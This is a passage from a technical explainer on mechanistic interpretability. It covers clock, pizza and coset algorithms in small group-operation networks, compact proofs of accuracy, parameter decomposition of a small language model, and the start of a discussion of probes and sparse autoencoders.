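which are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. The right answer scores 1, and its neighbours on the clock score 0.866. Modulo 113, the lead over the nearest wrong answer would be only about 0.0015, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. They all peak at the right answer but disagree elsewhere. On the 12-hour clock, adding a second frequency that turns 150° per hour gives the right answer a total of 2 and the best wrong answer a total of 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

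They found that the weights from the neurons to the outputs lay almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of w(a + b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) much worse, whereas removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

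The account is weaker on step 2, which requires products of a's numbers and b's numbers. A ReLU neuron cannot directly multiply its inputs. Nanda and colleagues showed that about 85% of the neurons give outputs close to simple formulas containing such products, but they did not derive this from how a ReLU works. In the same month, Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) instead derived algebraically a set of weights that solves the task in a simpler network. Those weights are also waves, with phases that make them reinforce each other at the right answer.

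### Clock and pizza

Five months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the clock and reported that similar networks often run a different one. They trained two models to add modulo 59. Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that it mixed all positions equally whatever the input. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

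Model A's algorithm, the pizza, averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (−0.683, −0.183), which lies inside the circle in the direction 195°. That is half of 390°, the angle for 13 hours, so doubling it gives one o'clock again. The network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues' simplest version of the procedure turns this midpoint into a direction of about 27°, close enough to 30° for the network to output 1. The algorithm is called the pizza because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, and the network finds the pair that contains the midpoint.

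Averaging two points on the circle gives a weaker signal the further apart they are, because their midpoint is closer to the centre. In the idealised pizza algorithm, the score for the right answer is the clock algorithm's score times |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Difference a − b | Clock score of right answer | Pizza score of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
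| 8 + 5 = 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 9 + 4 = 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

This dependence on a − b distinguishes the two algorithms. Model A's scores for the right answer varied strongly with a − b, while Model B's didn't. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of Model A's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, Model A was right on only 32.8% of inputs, and its accuracy fell to zero for some values of a − b. The full network avoids these failures by using several circles, because the pairs that are opposite each other differ from circle to circle.

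A second sign is symmetry. The same small change has an equal effect on a midpoint whether it is made to a's embedding or to b's, but this is generally not true of a product. Zhong and colleagues measured the agreement between the two effects at 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B.

The clock and the pizza are different algorithms that fit different trained networks. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), their embeddings have the same form, but they differ after the attention step because the clock adds angles, which requires multiplication, while the pizza adds vectors. Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting that blends fixed attention with learned attention. As they increased it, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher values. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock on some circles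 and the pizza on others.

Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description cleanly. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% passed the test for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the rest, the embedded numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and they left those algorithms for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls circular structure "a robust empirical regularity" and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. Part of the disagreement may come from Zhong and colleagues' strict cut-off, a score of 99.5% on a measure of circularity, which would exclude networks with imperfect circles.

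### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Numbers under modular addition form a group, a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo every combination. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the trigonometric algorithm was one case of a method that works for any finite group.

Their answer relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. On their account, the network looks up the matrices of a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by multiplying the product by the matrix of c's inverse and taking the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c's inverse cancels the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane, their entries are the cosines and sines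 that Nanda and colleagues found, and the trace of a rotation by θ is 2·cos θ. The two accounts therefore differ only in generality, since the clock is this algorithm applied to one kind of group.

The main test case was S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. Two representations dominated the trained network. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4-by-4 matrix. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and removing the remaining variation did not hurt performance. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrix of the product almost exactly from the hidden activations. When they removed the directions that encoded the standard matrix, the loss rose from about two millionths to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

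Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random seed, networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that every network uses circuits from the same family, but we can't infer from one network which of those circuits another will use.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and concluded that the networks run a different algorithm. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. A coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the group. For instance, the permutations that leave object 5 in place form a smaller group, and those that move object 5 to position 1 form one of that group's cosets.

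Consider a neuron that tests whether the product of two permutations takes 5 to place 1. The right-hand permutation acts first and takes 5 to some place k. The product takes 5 to 1 only if the left-hand permutation then takes k to 1. The neuron receives one number from each permutation:

| Place k | From the right-hand permutation, if it takes 5 to k | From the left-hand permutation, if it takes k to 1 |
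|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match. If the right-hand permutation takes 5 to 3 and the left-hand one takes 2 to 1, the sum is 0 + 2 = 2, so the neuron fires, indicating that the product does not take 5 to 1. A partner neuron with the signs reversed fires when the sum is negative. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each pairing of an object with a place, identify any permutation of five objects.

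In 228 networks trained on S5 or S6 (permutations of six objects), over 99% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets. When Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of one permutation's contribution in the S5 networks, accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both signs left it at 100%, as the cancellation explanation predicts. Replacing the ReLU in these networks with an absolute value, which lets one neuron compute what otherwise takes two, lowered the average loss from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. They point out that the representation account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

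For cosets like the one above, the two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. The twenty-five yes-or-no answers, arranged in a five-by-five grid, form the permutation matrix of the product, and subtracting a constant part from that matrix leaves the standard representation. A hidden layer with clean coset tests would therefore also contain the matrix that Chughtai and colleagues recovered. The two accounts can also give the same final scores, because the number of objects that the product and c send to the same place is one more than the trace of the standard matrix.

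The accounts differ on how the hidden layer computes the product of a and b. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They also deny that the accounts are equivalent in general, because S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven basic representations, and circuits for the same subgroup used different representations in different runs.

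### Turning explanations into proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to settle the matter with compact proofs, a method they took from Gross and colleagues. A compact proof guarantees that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs, and producing it takes less computation than trying them all. Unlike the mechanistic estimates of the previous section, this guaranteed share must never exceed the true accuracy.

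The proof comes from a program, the verifier, which receives the weights and an explanation:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
2. It works out how far the right answer leads every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. It bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs where the lead is larger than the possible difference.

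Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network. If the real network's scores can change that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must also be right. If they could change it by 6, the verifier can't count that input as correct, even though the network may well be right. A wrong explanation can therefore only weaken the guarantee. A better explanation should tighten the bound by bringing the idealised network closer to the real one, and should reveal regularities that save computation.

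Trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations in S5 gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of how the network works. For the coset account, Wu and colleagues built a verifier that used the worst case for everything the account didn't specify, such as how large the sum must be when the two places don't match. For all 100 networks they trained, the verifier's guaranteed lower bound on accuracy was 0%. They report no useful bound from the earlier explanations alone, and they criticize the representation account for treating the ReLU step as a black box.

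Their own account adds that the matrices of a representation can permute a small set of vectors, which is missing from both papers. The standard representation of S5 has five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each permutation of the five objects permutes them. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons. When all the pairs are present, a change to either input changes the scores in a matching, predictable way, so the verifier has to run the idealised network on only one pair of inputs instead of 14,400.

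This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues had seen networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest set of vectors for the other one has ten members, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

The new verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Its guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of vectors. In the 55% of networks without such a defect, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

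Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's weights from one input fit their description exactly when they have both properties reported in the earlier papers, a single representation and constant values on cosets. All of their networks had both. The two earlier papers had given correct and compatible descriptions of the same neurons. They disagreed about how the neurons work together, which neither had explained.

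Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates an informal account into a program may do it too pessimistically. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. This gave them a second reason for doubt, because it showed that passing the interventions did little to confirm the coset account, even though failing them could have refuted it.

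### One template for all of them

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets someone do modular addition in smaller pieces. To add 8 and 11 on a 12-hour clock, one can find the sum's remainders on division by 3 and by 4, which are 1 and 3. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, the set of numbers on the clock that leave that remainder, and the answer is 7, the only number in both cosets.

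Because a prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use approximate cosets rather than exact ones. These are sets of numbers that lie close together when one counts round the circle in steps of a fixed size. A neuron with a given frequency is active only when the answer falls in such a set. A single frequency leaves many possible answers, so the network combines several frequencies to narrow them to one.

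They also prove how many frequencies this takes, assuming that every neuron follows a simple wave and that the frequencies are random. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four frequencies are enough for at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of its own score. Multiplying the modulus by ten raises the number only to six. This fits the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network. Gromov's solution uses every available frequency, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks of that type stop using them all once they have trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer, though the researchers don't know why.

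In networks with one to four layers, replacing neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy. In transformers with more than one layer, the fits for neurons in later layers also needed terms in a + b, as in the clock algorithm.

On this view, the clock and the pizza are one algorithm at a coarse level of description and two at a finer one. McCracken and colleagues compare them to versions of a search procedure that store their data differently. The comparison seems fair, but the coarse description omits whether the network's confidence depends on a − b, the property that first distinguished the two. Predicting which inputs a slightly damaged network will get wrong requires the finer description.

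The claim to cover permutations as well is less secure. It rests on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits, which Wu and colleagues had found incomplete. McCracken and colleagues also did not examine the groups between the cyclic groups and the permutation groups. Their evidence is mainly good fits and preserved accuracy, and the coset account had passed similar tests.

### Candidates nobody had listed

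When Nanda and colleagues tested the trigonometric algorithm, no one had described the pizza algorithm. Their ablations compared the network with and without the trigonometric algorithm, so they could not have shown that it explained the network better than a rival. But one of their measurements did rule out the pizza algorithm. In a network that uses only the pizza algorithm, the cosine of w(a + b) can explain at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance along the directions they examined, because the algorithm's signal also varies with a − b. They measured at least 93%.

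Model A shows the opposite risk, that choosing the best candidate from a fixed list can give the wrong algorithm. A researcher who considered only the clock would have found that it explained about 75% of the variance in the scores from each circle, and could have wrongly concluded that the network runs a noisy clock.

Each new candidate explanation came from something the previous one didn't explain. Zhong and colleagues followed up the dependence on a − b, and Stander and colleagues followed up the neurons that took only a few values. Wu and colleagues realised that they didn't understand some of their networks only when the proofs failed, because those networks were accurate and had both previously reported properties. About half of their S5 networks still lack a full explanation, as do the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside as non-circular.

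## Splitting a language model's weights into separate mechanisms

Most neurons in the modular addition networks had one recognisable function, but neurons in language models are rarely so easy to interpret. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe neurons, attention heads and layers as the most straightforward units to divide a network into, but note that these often don't match individual computations that people can interpret.

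A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. One reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Several attention heads, which run in parallel within a transformer layer, can jointly carry out one computation. A whole layer does too much at once to count as one mechanism.

Most attempts to find better units work on activations. For example, researchers train a substitute layer, called a transcoder, to imitate an original layer with only a few units active at a time. But a transcoder has a different form from the original layer, so findings about it don't carry over directly to the network's own weights. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour. Larger transcoders also tend to replace one broad unit with several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting.

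Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead. It relies on a network not using all its weights on every input. In the XOR network, the hidden unit h2 is 0 on the input (1, 0), so the weight of −2 from h2 to the output has no effect. On (1, 1), the same weight lowers the output from 2 to 0. Weights that the network repeatedly uses together may form a mechanism.

### A matrix as a sum of parts

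The current versions of the method write each weight matrix W as a sum:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each term is a part, called a "subcomponent" in the literature. Given an input x, it computes V_c·x, a number that measures how much of the direction V_c the input contains, and outputs that number times U_c. V_c is therefore the part's read direction and U_c is its write direction. Each part is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of matrix apart from zero.

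A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how a part can be unused on one input and needed on another. With semicolons between the rows:

W = [3 1; 1 3]

A = [2 2; 2 2]

B = [1 −1; −1 1]

A and B add up to W. A reads the direction (1, 1) and writes (2, 2), while B reads and writes (1, −1).

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
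| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |

On the input (1, 1), we can multiply B by any number, including 0, without changing the output. On (1, −1), multiplying B by 0 makes the output zero.

But the same matrix also splits exactly into its two columns, [3 0; 1 0] and [0 1; 0 3]. If the network only receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), then A and B make the better split, because each input uses only one of them but would use both columns. If the network only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns are better. Parameter decomposition therefore needs data about the network's inputs, because researchers can't determine the right split from the weights alone.

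Bushnaq and colleagues make four demands on a decomposition:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- Ablating any selection of the unneeded parts, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the last demand, the whole network could count as a single part. The third demand is the strictest, and it rules out splitting the network into a lookup table. Suppose someone invents a separate part for every training input, which gives the right output on that input but has nothing to do with how the network works. They then add a leftover part that makes the sum correct, and declare it unneeded on every input. This lookup table meets the first demand and needs only one part per input, but it fails the third because switching some of the other parts back on would make the output wrong.

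The same thing can happen with the small matrix. If we add two more parts, A and −A, the sum is still W, and ablating both changes nothing. But ablating only −A leaves an extra A, so the output on (1, 1) becomes (8, 8). Under the third demand, both parts are therefore needed on that input, which counts against including them under the second.

Meeting the third demand would also let researchers combine explanations. The parts needed for one input, together with those needed for another, would still give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could keep combining explanations of single inputs until they had explained the whole network.

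The method allows for superposition by letting a matrix have more parts than it has rows or columns. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so if a two-by-two matrix has three parts with different read directions, those directions cannot all be perpendicular. An input meant for one part then produces a small response in another. The network can work well despite this interference, but "unchanged" in the third demand has to mean "nearly unchanged".

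### Three versions of the method

The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, appeared in early 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identifies three problems with it. Each component was a full set of weights, so every additional component took as much memory as the network itself. The method estimated a component's importance from gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change and often predict poorly what happens when the component is removed. It then kept the k most important components on each input, and the researcher had to choose k in advance. Even in toy models, the method recovered the known mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings.

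The stochastic version saves memory by using rank-one parts, each confined to a single weight matrix. It also replaces gradients and the fixed k with a direct definition: a part matters on an input to the extent that one can't ablate it. A helper network learns to predict this as a number g between 0 and 1, the part's causal importance. Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. Run the original network on an input.
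2. Have the helper network predict g for every part.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between its g and 1.
4. Run the network again with the resulting weights and compare the outputs.
5. Adjust the parts and the helper network to reduce the difference, while penalising high values of g and any gap between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A part with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full, so changing its strength must not disrupt the model's output.

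The researchers tested this on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, including networks with superposition and networks that spread a mechanism over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of them, including two models that the attribution-based version could hardly handle. This is the best evidence that the approach can find the right parts when they exist. However, a mechanism can consist of several rank-one parts, and these tests don't show how to group them when the mechanisms are unknown. In the toy models, the researchers could see which parts belonged together because they already knew the mechanisms.

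In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to networks that process sequences. They first had to change the helper network, which originally processed each position separately. In a phrase like "the river bank, the bank manager", it might have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance. Their version also uses the other words.

The first test used a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. In a random sequence, a special token appears once in the middle and again at the end, and the network has to predict which token followed it the first time. This takes two steps. At the token after the first special token, the network records that the previous token was special. At the special token at the end, it uses this record to find the token that followed the first one and copies its identity.

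The decomposition recovered both steps. It used one part for each of the five weight matrices that control attention or pass on the marker, and eleven for the matrix that copies the token's identity. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more parts because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed network nearly matched the original in its outputs and its second-layer attention. Its first-layer attention differed much more, so matching outputs didn't guarantee matching internal computations.

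They also decomposed GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The two sentences needed 96 parts. Suppressing two parts that were active only on Bryant's name made the model much less likely to answer "basketball", and suppressing one part active on "Woods" did the same for "golf". Each change had little effect on the other fact. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

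Christensen and Smith acknowledge that using only two sentences as data creates a risk. Most of the weights do nothing on those sentences, so training can fill the unused parts with computations that the original network never did. They tried to prevent this by swapping only some of the decomposed matrices into the network at a time. Successfully suppressing a fact also doesn't show where the network stores it, because earlier research found that one can edit a fact in a place where the network doesn't store it.

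The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from an April 2026 paper by a team led by researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The team had found that random ablations were enough for toy models but caused problems in language models. With thousands of parts, random strengths test the average case and almost never hit the worst combination. VPD therefore adds a second set of ablations, using an optimiser to search for the strengths that damage the output most. The optimiser can change a part's strength only as far as the part's g allows.

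VPD also penalises parts for doing unrelated jobs. Suppose one part does two jobs, each needed four times in a batch of text. The earlier penalty is the same for one part needed eight times as for two parts needed four times each. The new penalty for a part needed n times is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n). The combined part scores 8 × 3.17, or about 25.4, and two separate parts score 2 × 4 × 2.32, or about 18.6, so training favours splitting the combined part.

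### A language model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP weight matrices. The model is small by 2026 standards, with about half as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They provided 38,912 parts for the decomposition, and about 10,000 came into use during its training. On average, the model needs 205 of these at each position in a text.

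The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different selections of its parts. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
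| Only parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 matters because even small improvements take a lot of computation late in training. With only the supposedly necessary parts, the model predicts about as well as it did after an eighth of its training, so the parts the decomposition discards must contain much of what the model learned later. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool similar to a transcoder, but they caution that figures for different models may not be comparable.

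Choosing the 205 parts also takes a large helper network. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model under study. It reads the model's activations at every position, including later ones that the model can't use when predicting the next word. The decomposition ran on about 13 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 52 billion for the original training. The helper network alone took roughly twice as much computation as training the model. Nobody has explained how the helper network selects parts, so the claim that an input needs certain parts rests on tests of the helper network's predictions.

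Most of the parts seem to have recognisable roles. One responds to coordinating conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words about position in time. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several text samples and asked it to pick the one that didn't activate a given part. VPD's parts did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored values of g below 0.1.

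Whether VPD is more accurate than transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders with similar numbers of active units, for all three ways of counting active units. But those transcoders had learned to copy activations layer by layer, whereas VPD had trained on the model's final output. When the transcoders trained on the final output too, VPD no longer had an advantage. The best transcoder increased the loss by 0.23 with 16 active units per layer, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

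However, these transcoders were fragile. They were trained on the original network's activations, and the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when they instead received activations that the earlier transcoders had altered. For VPD, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test. A transcoder that works only under its training conditions has probably learned to compensate for particular errors instead of learning what the layer does. That is a good reason to prefer VPD for explanation, even where a transcoder is more accurate.

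VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. As the number of available parts rose from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the units they had. In a second test, 57% of the units in a smaller transcoder had several close matches in a larger one, compared with only 2.7% of the parts in a smaller VPD decomposition. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD's parts had few close matches of any kind from one decomposition to another.

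### Searching for the worst ablation

VPD's central claim is that the model doesn't need the parts VPD marks as unneeded. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a new search for harmful ablations. They measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
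|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After a short search, the model still produces text that makes some sense. A longer search finds combinations that destroy the model's predictions, even though the search mostly changes parts classified as unneeded in the decomposition. VPD therefore doesn't strictly meet its third requirement.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it shouldn't fully meet the demand. With superposition, each inactive mechanism adds a little interference, and these contributions roughly cancel. An unrestricted search could ablate all the inactive mechanisms that push the output one way and keep all the ones that push it the other way. The damage would then come from thousands of tiny effects that no useful explanation would mention. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same ablation strengths for all 128 text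 sequences in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs.

This argument explains why some damage is acceptable, but not how much. The researchers suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it survives the ablations people actually want to make. They also think decompositions could be much more robust than VPD's. Until someone sets a threshold, we can't tell whether the collapse at 160 steps comes from harmless interference or from mechanisms the decomposition has missed.

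### Attention spread over several heads

Earlier work on attention mostly took the head as its unit. Each head scores pairs of positions in a text by multiplying the later position's activations by a query matrix and the earlier position's by a key matrix, then taking the dot product of the results. A high score means that the later position takes in more information from the earlier one. Decomposing both matrices turns the score into a sum over pairs of parts, each contributing

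(V_Q·x) × (U_Q·U_K) × (V_K·y)

Here x and y are the activations at the later and earlier positions, respectively. The first factor measures how strongly the query part responds to x, and the last factor measures how strongly the key part responds to y. The middle factor comes from the weights and measures how well the two parts match. It differs between heads, and in this model it also depends on the distance between the positions.

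In the model's second layer, every query and key part spans more than one head. One query part and one key part are active on nearly every token, and in several heads they match most strongly at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated this query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending to them. Ablating any other query part made no visible difference. The head that someone studying whole heads would call the "previous token head" gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads do part of the same job.

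The same query part also works with a key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks, which directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A single head is too small a unit to capture the whole job of looking back at recent tokens, which several heads share, but too large to separate that job from attending to boundaries, because this head does both.

Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It has two main partners, a key part for "it" and one for "there", and together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there are". In "she is", the query part usually responds just as strongly, but no partner is active, so ablating it makes little difference. This shows why VPD measures a part's activity and its importance separately. The detector is crude, since it can link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

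### A pronoun circuit and an edit by hand

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. To find the circuit behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that would preserve it. They did this twice, once with a search for harmful ablations and once without.

Without the search, six parts were enough. Four pass on information about "princess" that favours a female pronoun, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when an optimiser chose the strengths of the parts outside the circuit, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her" by themselves, but they are an incomplete explanation because they leave out whatever keeps the rest of the model from predicting something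 else.

The version that took harmful ablations into account has 150 parts, and the researchers did not try to explain all of them. Its two strongest pathways are almost the same as those in the small circuit. Under the same kind of attack, it keeps the probability at 0.443.

For "The prince lost", where the next word is "his", they found a circuit of 160 parts, 95 of which are also in the first circuit. A six-part circuit also predicts "his". It still predicted "his" when they ran it on the princess sentence, which suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something overrides that default.

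Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same weakness as the six-part one, because researchers usually find circuits by ablating everything outside them in a single fixed way. If so, a circuit can have low error and still leave out much of the mechanism. They tested this only on a few predictions by their own model.

Even the larger circuit is not an algorithm. Its connections show how strongly one part influences another on this sentence, but these strengths are estimated from gradients and can be misleading. The connections don't show how a part's input determines its output, and nobody could compute the model's answer from the diagram alone. In the terms of the first section, the decomposition gives a "where" and leaves most of the "what" to be worked out. The hard step is working out what the MLP neurons do, because each can combine many parts in a non-linear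 way. A first measurement suggests that most parts interact strongly with only a few others, but the researchers call it crude.

The method also allows direct edits to the weights. The team found a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but not to colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

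For comparison, the researchers trained small add-ons to the same weight matrix to do the same job. Compared with the manual edit, an add-on trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby words but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers say they picked this task because it looked easy. Still, the experiment shows that they understood one part well enough to predict the result of changing it, the kind of understanding Sharkey and colleagues ask for.

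### Whether there is one right decomposition

A decomposition starts from random numbers, so a different start could lead to different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated theirs with five random seeds, matched each part to the most similar one in another run, and averaged the similarities. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| What they compared | Average best match |
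|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole parts | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole parts before training | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. It is lowest for whole parts because both directions have to match. Agreement is much higher for transcoders trained layer by layer, perhaps because they have to reproduce every activation, which allows fewer alternatives. But some of those activations don't affect the output, so higher agreement doesn't mean that these transcoders describe the mechanism more accurately.

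Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They say a decomposition with the four properties would be a strong candidate for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, if such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Many different settings of a network's weights can work equally well, and they think the same may be true of decompositions. There would then be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the network.

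Their experiment can't confirm this, because none of the decompositions fully meets the demands. Two runs may disagree because the network has several equally good decompositions, or because both runs stopped short of a single best one. The toy models don't help to distinguish these explanations, since their designers built in the mechanisms that the method recovered. A clearer test would be to make the decompositions much more robust and see whether they become more alike.

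## Measuring the internal states of a running network, and what limits it

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights, but most work on language models starts from activations. These numbers are easy to read, but it is hard to work out which ones to read, on which inputs, and what they mean.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. They keep the network's weights fixed while they train the probe. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give parts of speech as an example. The probe should predict determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun from the activations for each word of "The cat meows for dinner".

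A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it finds a property only if the network stores it along a direction in activation space. A non-linear probe can find more, but it may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. In the XOR network, for example, a linear probe fails on the inputs because no weighted sum of x and y with a cut-off gives XOR, but it succeeds on the hidden layer, where XOR is h1 − 2·h2. A non-linear probe with two hidden units would succeed even on the raw inputs, because it could learn the computation that the network performs later, and its accuracy would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's.

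Davies and Khakzar mention an extreme case in which a captioning system uses a language model trained to describe images from the activations of a fixed image network. The language model is formally a probe, but it is plainly learning much of the task itself.

Even a linear probe shows only that information about a property is present in the network's internal states. To find out whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the network's output changes. Probing also requires the researcher to think of the property first.

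### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for properties that nobody has named in advance. It is a separate network with one hidden layer, usually many times wider than the layer under study. Researchers train it to reproduce that layer's activations with only a few of its hidden units active at once. For a list of activations h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

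where σ is a function that sets most of the entries of z to zero. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. It also limits the number of active units, either with a penalty or, in the "TopK" version, by keeping only the k largest. Each hidden unit, or feature, has its own direction in activation space, and ĥ is (apart from the constant b_dec) a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. To label a feature, researchers or a language model look at the texts on which it is most active.

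The method assumes a particular kind of superposition, in which an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, x = Σ a_j·f_j, with many more directions than neurons and most of the a_j equal to zero (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*).

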